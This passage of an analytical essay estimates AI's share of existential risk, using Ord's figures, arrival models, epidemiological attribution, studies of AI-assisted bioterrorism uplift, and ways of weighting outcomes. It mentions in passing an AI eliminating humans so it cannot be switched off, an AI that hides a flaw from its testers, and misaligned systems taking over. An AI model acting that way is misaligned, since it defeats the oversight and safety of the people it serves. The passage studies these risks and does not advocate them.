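| Halves every 17 years | 80% | 80% |
| Halves every 173 years | 63% | 38% |
| Continues unchanged | 60% | 10% |

A constant 1% risk per century from other sources has little effect on AI's share over the next 100 years. Over the whole future, it has the same effect as not reducing those risks, because if humanity survives AI's arrival, another catastrophe eventually happens either way.

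Even a small chance that other risks persist forever greatly reduces AI's share of existential risk over the whole future. With a 10% chance that they continue unchanged and a 90% chance that they end when transformative AI arrives, AI's share is 88% for the next century but only 51% for the whole future. Someone who accepts Beckstead's point about overconfidence should therefore be wary of any claim that AI makes up nearly all future existential risk.

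### Does the risk from AI itself end?

The figures above are based on the assumption that AI is dangerous only when it arrives. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, only one of which resembles a single moment of danger.

Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips eliminates humans so that they cannot switch it off. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society. AI might spread disinformation, help criminals attack computer networks and put many people out of work, until society collapses irreversibly after a shock it would otherwise have survived.

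Accumulative risk can begin before transformative AI arrives and keep growing for decades afterwards. *The Economics of p(doom)* classifies gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the world, as accumulative. If most AI risk is accumulative, AI's share of each year's risk need not fall after transformative AI arrives. Kasirzadeh describes how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but does not estimate its probability, so the argument does not show how large this part of AI risk is.

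Decisive risk may also persist if each new generation of AI systems brings its own transition. A method that controls one system may fail on a more capable successor. If the first generation carries a 10% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total risk is about 19%. If every generation carries a 10% risk, humanity's chance of surviving seven of them is about 48%.

Aligned AI systems might make later transitions safer by helping researchers test newer ones. This would help less if competing developers skipped the tests to save time. A developer could also miss a flaw if the older system had the same flaw and did not report it.

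Even a small risk from each new generation of AI could keep AI's share high. Suppose AI arrives in 10 years with a 10% risk, and a new generation follows every five years after that, each with a 0.5% risk. If other risks persist unchanged, AI's share of the next century's risk is about 73%, compared with 60% if only the arrival is dangerous. The later generations raise total risk from 17% to 24%.

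### When some risks end and others appear

Transformative AI may end some risks, slowly reduce others, and create new ones. Natural hazards might be among the easiest to remove, but removing them would barely change AI's share of existential risk.

Older man-made dangers could last longer. In a comment on leopold's post, Trammell guessed that most of the current yearly risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and little from ongoing research. Stockpiles would remain after transformative AI arrives unless governments agreed to dismantle them. AI might make that easier by helping inspectors check that rivals had kept their promises.

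New technologies could create dangers that take the place of those AI removes. Nielsen (2024) describes this as a recurring problem that also affects genetic engineering, nanotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy the civilization that draws them. If AI speeds up research, people will reach any such inventions sooner.

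Ord's table of risks gives an idea of how this could affect persistence. Suppose AI eliminates the risks from pandemics and natural hazards, halves those from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and leaves the "unforeseen" and "other" rows unchanged. About 61% of the background risk then remains. If new inventions also double the unforeseen risks, 98% remains. If AI arrives in 10 years, its share of the next century's risk is 69% in the first case and 60% in the second.

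Persistence can exceed 100%. If the background hazard rate doubled after AI arrived, AI's share of existential risk would be about 45%, even though its arrival would be no less dangerous.

### What evidence would help

A long period without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that other risks had ended. Suppose someone thinks these risks are equally likely to end or persist when transformative AI arrives, and 20 years then pass without one. At Ord's background rate, there was a 98.5% chance of this even if the risks had persisted, so the probability that they have ended should rise only from 50% to 50.4%.

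Changes in the causes of risk would be better evidence of whether other risks will persist. Those risks would be more likely to end if rival governments let AI-assisted inspectors into their laboratories and dismantled weapons under the inspectors' supervision, or if several dangerous outbreaks were stopped at their source. They would be more likely to persist if arsenals grew while AI became more powerful, and governments kept their best AI systems for military use.

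The Kuznets curve implies that people give up a growing fraction of possible consumption for safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think this figure greatly understates safety effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. If a broader measure of safety spending rose faster than income, that would support their theory. If new dangers kept appearing while that spending rose, the middle case would be more likely.

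The most useful evidence about AI itself would come from comparing generations of systems. The danger would look more like a single transition if methods of control kept working on more capable systems without major changes, and more like a lasting risk if the methods that worked on each generation failed on the next. Accumulative risk would be harder to detect, but one sign would be institutions taking longer to recover from each new shock.

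## Who gets the blame when AI makes another danger worse?

The arrival model treats AI risk and background risk as separate, but one catastrophe can belong to both. Suppose a person creates a pathogen with an AI model's help, and the resulting pandemic destroys humanity's future. Neither the person nor the AI would have caused it alone. A forecaster could count this as AI risk, pandemic risk, both, or a separate kind of risk that needs both causes, and AI's share of existential risk depends on that choice.

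### Counting one pandemic in different ways

Suppose, with invented numbers, that total existential risk over a century is 10%. AI systems that escape human control contribute 4 percentage points, pandemics that don't involve AI contribute 2, pandemics that people could cause only with AI's help contribute 2, and everything else contributes 2.

| Where AI-assisted pandemics go (invented numbers) | AI | Pandemics | Both causes together | Other | Sum |
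|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under pandemics | 40% | 40% | – | 20% | 100% |
| Under AI | 60% | 20% | – | 20% | 100% |
| Under both | 60% | 40% | – | 20% | 120% |
| In a column of their own | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a disease has several causes. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example of 1,000 people who smoke and have worked with asbestos, 35 of whom get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, nine cases come from smoking alone, four come from asbestos alone, and 21 need both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71%. (The paper prints 61%, an arithmetic slip.) The percentages add up to 157% because each includes the 21 cases that need both causes.

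This happens with real data too. Lee and Wu (2023) note in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* that published shares for five causes of oesophageal cancer add up to 115.8%, which leaves no room for any other cause. Their method gives each combination of causes its own share. The five causes acting separately account for 41.9% of deaths, combinations of them for 32.7%, and everything else for 25.4%.

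A separate row makes the sum correct, but people deciding what to do still need the overlapping figures. In Taiwan, chewing betel quid alone explains 18.5% of men's deaths from oral cancer, and chewing combined with smoking explains another 27.1%. Lee and Wu point out that ending betel chewing would prevent both groups of deaths, or 45.6%. Similarly, a government should count AI-assisted pandemics in full both when deciding whether to restrict AI models and when deciding whether to regulate laboratories. The double counting does harm only if someone adds the two figures.

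Another remedy is to remove the causes one at a time and see how much risk each removal prevents. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, explain that the result depends on the order of removal, and that averaging over all possible orders gives shares that add up correctly. In the invented example, removing AI first prevents 6 of the 10 points of risk. If pandemics are removed first, removing AI prevents only 4. The average gives AI a share of 50%, but that figure doesn't correspond to the effect of any actual policy.

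### How much AI adds to biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to measure how much language models add to the danger. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

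If AI caused the whole increase, 80% of the higher figure would be risk that requires both a person and an AI model. The true fraction could be smaller, because forecasters may have imagined that a world with such capable AI would also differ in other ways. Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safety rules and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. One safeguard applies to AI and the other to biotechnology, so the reduction can't be credited to either field alone.

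*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by combining historical cases with expert judgment. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI made the necessary skills more common and helped with planning. It estimates that this increase would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is far fewer than Covid caused, so neither study's figures can go straight into a table of existential risks.

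A laboratory trial gave more reassuring results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

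The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI beat experts on several written tests, though the AI models often scored even higher on their own.

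The trial surprised most forecasters. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

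The same forecasters would revise their estimates again if newer models did better. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% of the AI group did. The 2025 trial is already a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than the ones it tested.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study, as Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with Wiblin for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some recent evidence supports him. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the users as scientists, and *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says they had hidden their countries while asking for help making pathogens or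 toxins more dangerous. A trained scientist can already do much of the laboratory work that the novices failed at, so even modest help from AI could matter more.

### Nuclear war and cyberattacks

AI can make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each could still strike back after a surprise attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could weaken this deterrence by making it easier to find an opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines. A country that had located them all might hope to destroy them first. Its opponent might fear such an attack even if the search had failed, and prepare to launch sooner.

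The paper also warns that competition over autonomous weapons could increase tension between rivals and make them less willing to cooperate. Using AI to interpret warnings of an attack would add a different danger, since leaders have only minutes to decide whether the attack is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the report on, or it might have recognised the error faster.

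The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons when it designed Dead Hand, a system meant to launch a counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were killed. Ordinary launch procedures require several people to confirm an order, so deceiving one officer would not normally start a nuclear war. AI is more likely to cause one by misleading an entire government or by making a crisis worse.

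A war that began this way would need both nuclear arsenals and AI. Whether to count it under nuclear war or AI would matter less than the same choice does for pandemics, because nuclear war makes up so little of Ord's total risk estimate.

Cyberattacks are even harder to place in a table of existential risks, because they mostly cause harm through other systems. AI can help attackers find flaws in the software that runs power grids, water supplies and hospitals. A long blackout could kill many people, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that even an unprecedented disaster need not cause extinction, because people live in many places under different conditions and some would adapt. An argument that a disaster would cause extinction has to show why survival, outside help and recovery would all fail.

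A cyberattack could contribute to such a failure if it came during another disaster, for example by shutting down hospitals in a pandemic or disabling a warning system during a confrontation between nuclear powers. Counting the full risk of that pandemic or war again under "cyberattacks" would repeat the error in the oesophageal cancer figures.

### When AI also protects people

AI also helps defenders. It can help public health agencies detect outbreaks, and it can speed up vaccine design and find software flaws before attackers do. But a new vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and a software patch protects a machine only if someone installs it. Moulange thinks defensive technologies against biological threats receive too little investment.

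Knowledge that helps people defend against a danger often helps attackers too. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon. A company that blocked all such information would reduce attacks but also slow vaccine research.

This complicates the methods from epidemiology. Lee and Wu's method assumes that no cause ever prevents the disease, which is false for AI. In the invented example, pandemics contribute 4 points of risk, 2 of them with AI's help. Suppose that AI-designed vaccines and better detection have also prevented 1 point of pandemic risk. Removing AI would then cut the total risk from 10% to 5% (3 points from pandemics and 2 from other sources), so AI's share by this measure would be 50% instead of 60%.

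Ferguson and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which is that removing one cause of a disease can change the others. A better diet, for example, can lower blood pressure. Removing AI could likewise change how many people work in biology, how governments arm themselves, and how fast vaccines arrive. Nobody can observe a world without AI, so estimates of how much danger it has added will always depend partly on guesses.

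### Is the danger loss of control, or power?

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether humans or the system itself uses that power. He thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape control.

A deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern medicine possible, but it also led to nuclear weapons. There may also be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone, though no one knows of one today. Superintelligent systems might quickly find a recipe that people would have needed centuries to find, or would never have found, and could greatly reduce the skill and money needed to use it.

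Safeguards on any one system would not solve this problem. Armed forces and open-source developers would set different limits on their systems, and people could remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. If many groups can build superintelligence, the danger remains even when most of them are careful.

Nielsen accepts the objection that this is a worry about human ingenuity in general. AI matters because it would make that ingenuity available much faster and to many more people. The invention that caused a catastrophe might be a virus or a new kind of weapon, and a forecaster who counted only rogue AI would leave it out of AI's share of the risk.

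Nielsen also draws the unpopular conclusion that alignment research can increase the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made ChatGPT much more polite and helped make it a commercial success. That success drew money and talent into a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who probably needs it but will swim worse after training nothing else.

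Critics reply that institutions usually deal with new dangers as they appear, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Experts can also misjudge a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

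The weakest step in the argument is the claim that there is a recipe for ruin that attackers could use before defenders could respond. Nielsen acknowledges that arguments about superintelligence still rely on simple models. The case for including AI-assisted misuse in AI's share is strong, but the argument provides no basis for estimating how much it adds.

There is also a good case for counting only loss of control. If superintelligence speeds up all research, it will be among the causes of nearly every later danger. AI's share would then approach 100% even if nobody lost control of a system, and the figure would no longer help a donor choose between alignment research and biosecurity. The narrow definition also matches how people divide the work, since clean air and better protective equipment stop a pathogen whether or not AI helped design it.

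The narrow definition has a serious drawback, because AI companies can also prevent these pandemics. In the 2025 survey, protecting AI models was one of the two safeguards that together reduced the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, and a table that counts only loss of control would omit that benefit. Sienicki and Sienicki separate misaligned AI, harmful human use, failures within organisations and unsafe competition because they may need different safeguards. Reporting loss of control and AI-assisted misuse on separate lines has the same advantage, and readers can add them together when they need the wider figure.

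### How far AI risk and biological risk overlap

Researchers already classify the same pandemic differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists biological and nuclear attacks by people who misuse AI among the risks of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also counts biological misuse as AI risk, but keeps it separate from misalignment.

In contrast, *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), a discussion among effective altruists, puts existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and biological risk at 1–3%. The biological figure, which largely comes from a colleague, probably includes the risk that people use AI to make worse pathogens, but not the risk that a misaligned AI system uses a pathogen to take over.

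These choices hardly affect AI's share if AI risk is already so high. If AI risk is 25% and biological risk is 2%, AI makes up 93% of their total, and counting half of the biological risk as AI risk raises this only to 96%. The effect is larger in Ord's table, where counting half of the risk from engineered pandemics as AI risk would raise AI's share from 53% to 61%, and counting all of it would raise it to 70%.

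Biology's importance depends much more on whether AI takeovers that use pathogens count as biological risk. If a third of Ajeya's AI risk involved a misaligned system using a pathogen (an invented figure), biological defences would be relevant to about 10 percentage points of risk instead of 2. Ajeya accepts that leaving these cases out makes biology look somewhat less important, but doesn't expect a huge difference, because a pathogen is only one way for AI to take over.

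*AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right*, a post on the EA Forum, tried to estimate the overlap between causes of a global catastrophe from Metaculus forecasts. The forecasts for each cause added up to 132%, and the post treated the extra 32 points as overlap. Its guess was that AI would be involved in about half of the 27% attributed to biology, which would make nearly half of AI risk biological. The post describes this share as suspiciously high. The method is also weak, because Metaculus totals can exceed 100% without any overlap when different groups answer each question.

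Some people think the overlap is nearly total for the next few decades, because a pathogen seems to be the only way AI could plausibly kill everyone that soon. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that biological weapons are very hard to make, that few groups have the skills to use AI to make them, and that AI also speeds up defence. On this view, misuse of AI in biology is a serious near-term danger but not an existential one.

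The same commenter thought that a misaligned superintelligence would have so many ways to attack that blocking one would hardly matter. If so, a takeover using a pathogen belongs under AI alone, because the system would have used another method if it couldn't use a pathogen. But if a pathogen were its only workable method, stopping the pathogen would prevent the catastrophe, and the case would belong under both AI and biology.

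### The effect on the arrival model

The way forecasters count can even determine whether AI's share rises or falls. In the arrival model, AI's share of the next century's risk is 93% if transformative AI arrives in 10 years and other risks then end. Suppose that earlier AI systems triple the background risk during those 10 years. (Tripling is only an assumption. The experts' fivefold increase, from 0.3% to 1.5%, applied to human-caused epidemics and not to background risk as a whole.)

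The risk from other causes before AI arrives then rises from 0.8% to 2.3%. The risk from AI's arrival falls from 9.9% to 9.8%, because humanity is slightly less likely to survive until then. Total risk rises from 10.7% to 12.1%, and the share from AI's arrival falls from 93% to 81%.

But AI's causal role has grown. Two thirds of the background risk before arrival, about 1.5 percentage points, now exists only because of AI. When this is added to the 9.8%, AI is responsible for about 94% of the total risk.

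The gap is much wider if the background risk stays tripled for the rest of the century. Total risk is then about 29%. The AI transition itself accounts for 34% of that total, and AI's share rises to 78% if its effect on the other dangers also counts. If the other risks instead continued at their original level, both shares would be 60%.

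## Does the answer depend on how risks are compared?

Forecasters who agree on which catastrophes to attribute to AI can still disagree about whether AI is the most important danger. One may mean that AI is the most likely cause of a catastrophe, while another may mean that removing the risk from AI would do the most good. They may also care about different outcomes or different people, or trust some estimates more than others. AI usually ranks first on Ord's figures, but its lead over nuclear war ranges from a factor of 100 to no lead at all, depending on how the risks are compared.

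### How much removing a risk lowers the total

Let p be the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if nothing else did so first, and q the same chance for all other sources together. If the two risks are independent, humanity survives both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Removing the risk from AI leaves a total of q, so it lowers the total by

p(1 − q)

The factor 1 − q is needed because removing AI risk achieves nothing in futures that another catastrophe would have ended anyway. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing a risk.

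Ord's estimates fit the formula because, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, each one assumes that no other existential catastrophe happens during the century. With p at 10% and a total risk of 1 in 6, q is about 7.4%. Removing AI risk then lowers the total by 9.3 percentage points, and removing everything else lowers it by 6.7. These reductions add up to slightly less than the total because both catastrophes would happen in 0.7% of futures, and removing only one of them would still leave the other.

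The formula has a much larger effect when the risks are high. If p is 90% and q is 50%, the total is 95%. Removing the first risk lowers the total by 45 points, while removing the second lowers it by only 5. The first risk is less than twice as likely as the second, but removing it achieves nine times as much. Once the first is gone, however, removing the second lowers the total by 50 points, so work on the smaller risk is worth ten times as much if someone else will eliminate the larger one.

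The same thing happens when people can only reduce risks. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the second from 40% to 80% gives it only a 3.2% chance. In the paper's first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

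Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected that this hardly matters if every risk is below about 10%. Elga mostly agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, cutting the first by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than cutting the second by one point. At Ord's levels of risk, people can simply compare how many percentage points of risk each project would remove.

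AI's share of the total doesn't show how much risk a given budget would remove, because some risks may be easier to reduce than others. Ord suggested that when nobody knows which are easier, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice* replies that the apparent source for this rule offers it only as a conjecture, and that some risks do look easier to reduce than others. Many of the remaining problems in biosecurity are matters of engineering and policy, while nobody knows exactly how the AI problem would unfold. Suppose the same budget could remove either a twentieth of the AI risk Ord estimated or a fifth of the risk he estimated from engineered pandemics. Spending it on AI would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk and spending it on pandemics would remove 0.67, even though Ord's estimate for AI is three times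 as large.

### When risks rise and fall together

Ord expected most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes. He advised people to test their conclusions by assuming first that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. This test gives the following results for Ord's own figures.

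| How the two risks overlap | Total risk | Reduction from removing AI | Reduction from removing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 10% | 2.6 points | 0 |
| As independent risks would | 16.7% | 9.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Not at all | 17.4% | 10 points | 7.4 points |

AI ranks first in all three rows. In the top row, AI would destroy every future that another danger would destroy, so removing the other dangers would save no futures.

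Real risks are probably far from the top row. For example, the world might be equally likely to turn out careful or careless. AI would carry a 2% risk and everything else 1% in the careful world, and 18% and 13.8% in the careless one. The averages match Ord's. The total risk is then 16.1%, and removing AI lowers it by 8.7 points, while removing the rest lowers it by 6.1. Although the two worlds differ greatly, these results are little more than half a point from those for independent risks, which supports Shulman and Thornley's view that plausible correlations would not greatly reduce total risk.

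Correlation between risks matters more when they share a cause that people could remove. Ord guessed that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate for nuclear war. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* observes that asking which risk is biggest makes sense only if people treat the risks as nearly separate. Ord's table doesn't list war between great powers, but preventing one might reduce existential risk more than eliminating most of the dangers in the table.

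### Which outcomes count

Ranking dangers by their contribution to total existential risk assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. According to EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, extinction may be somewhat better or worse than a permanent collapse of civilization, but the difference is tiny compared with what humanity loses in either case. The entry gives two exceptions. A catastrophe that creates suffering on an enormous scale could be far worse than extinction. Comparing risks this way can also be unfair to AI, as Ord noted, because it leaves out the chance that AI will bring humanity closer to its full potential.

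The choice of which outcomes to count can change the ranking of risks even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In the table below, the figures for nuclear war follow Ord's estimates of about 5% for a full-scale war this century and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by one. The other figures are invented. Each row includes the outcomes in the rows above it and adds another kind.

| Outcomes counted | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI's share |
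|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Plus collapse without recovery | 2% | 3% | 0.1% | 39% |
| Plus permanent loss of human control | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| Plus catastrophes followed by recovery | 11% | 10% | 5% | 42% |

The comparison therefore depends largely on how often humanity would recover. Ord's two nuclear figures imply that a full-scale war has about a 1 in 50 chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Pandemics look harder to recover from. Shulman and Thornley note that the median estimates in the 2008 Oxford survey were a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and a 2% chance of one that kills everyone, a ratio of 5 to 1.

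A nuclear war could still kill most people. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by Luisa Rodriguez that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer deaths, but still billions. Humanity's future would then depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. No industrial civilization has ever lost most of its people, so the 1 in 50 figure is a judgment without historical data to support it.

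Survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster. If a full-scale war had a 5% chance of happening and would add 10 percentage points to later existential risk, it would contribute 0.5 points indirectly, five times Ord's direct estimate. A table of risks should still count those 0.5 points only once.

### A world run by AI

People might survive an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* forecasts that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that the human species would survive past 2100 after losing control to AI at more than half, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping humanity alive would take a tiny part of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems caring very slightly about doing so would be enough.

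The argument shows that sparing people would take few resources, but a system that cared nothing for them would not give up even a tiny amount. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a completely indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether any powerful system would even slightly prefer to keep people alive.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts a future of almost no value as an existential catastrophe even if a misaligned superintelligence preserves humans, much as humans have preserved giant pandas. But an AI civilization might create something valuable. If it created half the value humanity could have, Ord's 10% AI risk would count as an expected loss of 5% of that value, and AI's share of the total expected loss would fall from 53% to 36%. AI would still rank above engineered pandemics unless the AI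 civilization created more than two thirds of the value humanity could have.

Counting partial losses can also reverse a decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 units when no catastrophe happens, removing the risk adds 1 unit on average and the lower quality subtracts 5. Someone who considers only existential risk would choose the world government, even though it lowers the future's average value from 99 units to 95.

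### The move away from extinction

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, seem to focus less on human extinction than they did a few years ago. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a move towards dangers that would leave people alive, especially a small group using AI to seize extreme power. If these dangers count as AI risks, the change raises AI's share. It also shifts attention from AI that escapes human control to AI that obeys the wrong people.

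Hutchinson gives three reasons the change may be justified. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago, so a system with completely alien goals seems less likely. Progress has been fast, but gradual enough for ambitious people to see what AI could do for them before governments adapt. The American government has become less respectful of the separation of powers and more opposed to safety laws.

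Hutchinson remains unsure how far to accept it. Extinction clearly lasts, whereas most attempts to shape the distant future fade, often within years. There are also social explanations, such as concentrated power being an easier danger to explain to the public than extinction.

The replies disagree about how much extinction differs from other risks. Ben Millwood argues that preventing extinction has a huge effect on the distant future only if the time of perils hypothesis is true. Its supporters usually expect space settlement to make humanity safe, but settlement could make ideas and political systems just as permanent. Rafael Ruiz adds that if only a few kinds of future come close to the best possible one, humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved.

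In his reply, MacAskill says he thinks technologically capable life would probably evolve again on Earth if a pandemic killed every human, and that AI would spread to the stars in essentially every world where it took control. He therefore estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will keep Earth's life from ever reaching the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization. AI takeover could be one of the largest dangers by the second measure, even though it hardly counts as one by the first.

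MacAskill also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they may not have represented the attendees as a whole.

### People alive now and people in the future

A person who cares only about people alive today has little reason to treat extinction as special. Maheshwari's *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only those people count, the first war does nearly as much harm as the second. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*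 explains Parfit's argument that most of the harm lies in the difference between the two wars if future generations count equally.

Counting all global catastrophes, rather than only existential ones, changes nuclear war's share of the risk more than AI's. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. AI makes up 56% of the combined risk from these three, and nuclear war 28%. If only existential catastrophes count, the risk from nuclear war falls to 0.1%, less than 1% of the total, and AI's share rises to 76%. The 56% figure somewhat overstates AI's share of global catastrophic risk, because Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions but allow recovery.

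AI can rank below nuclear war when risks are compared by the average person's chance of dying. If a full-scale nuclear war kills at least 5 in 9 people, a 5% chance of one gives the average person at least a 2.8% chance of dying in it. If an AI takeover kills 90% of people on average, a 10% chance of one gives a 9% chance of death. If it kills 25%, the chance of death is only 2.5%, slightly below the nuclear figure. Redwood Research says that the choice between 25% and 90% shouldn't much change what people do on typical worldviews, but it determines which danger is larger for someone who counts only deaths in the present generation.

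Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because voters would not accept the sacrifices that strict concern for all future people could require. They propose a set of American measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and estimate that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years.

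The 0.1-point reduction is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley argue that this estimate is conservative, but they don't derive it from data. On these assumptions, the benefits of the measures would still cover their cost if they lowered the risk by only 0.062 points. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points.

Work on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion of the plan's itemized total of about $320 billion, or 3%, although AI makes up more than half of the risk. Pandemic work takes most of the money, partly because it includes a national system for detecting pathogens in water. A danger with a large share of the risk does not necessarily need a large share of the budget. However, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person at the value American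 policymakers place on a life, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Concern for existing people could therefore justify spending far more on AI safety, if the spending reduced the risk.

Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to the distant future would. The best projects against AI and pandemics would qualify under either approach, and later projects achieve less. If safer research and early detection would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, whichever is done first removes half a percentage point and the other removes only a quarter of a point.

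The two approaches still differ on refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

### Comparing estimates with unequal evidence

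Ord's table compares risks estimated from very different kinds of evidence. Past records put an upper limit on the risk from natural hazards. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, long enough to produce well-documented close calls, while there is no record for superhuman AI.

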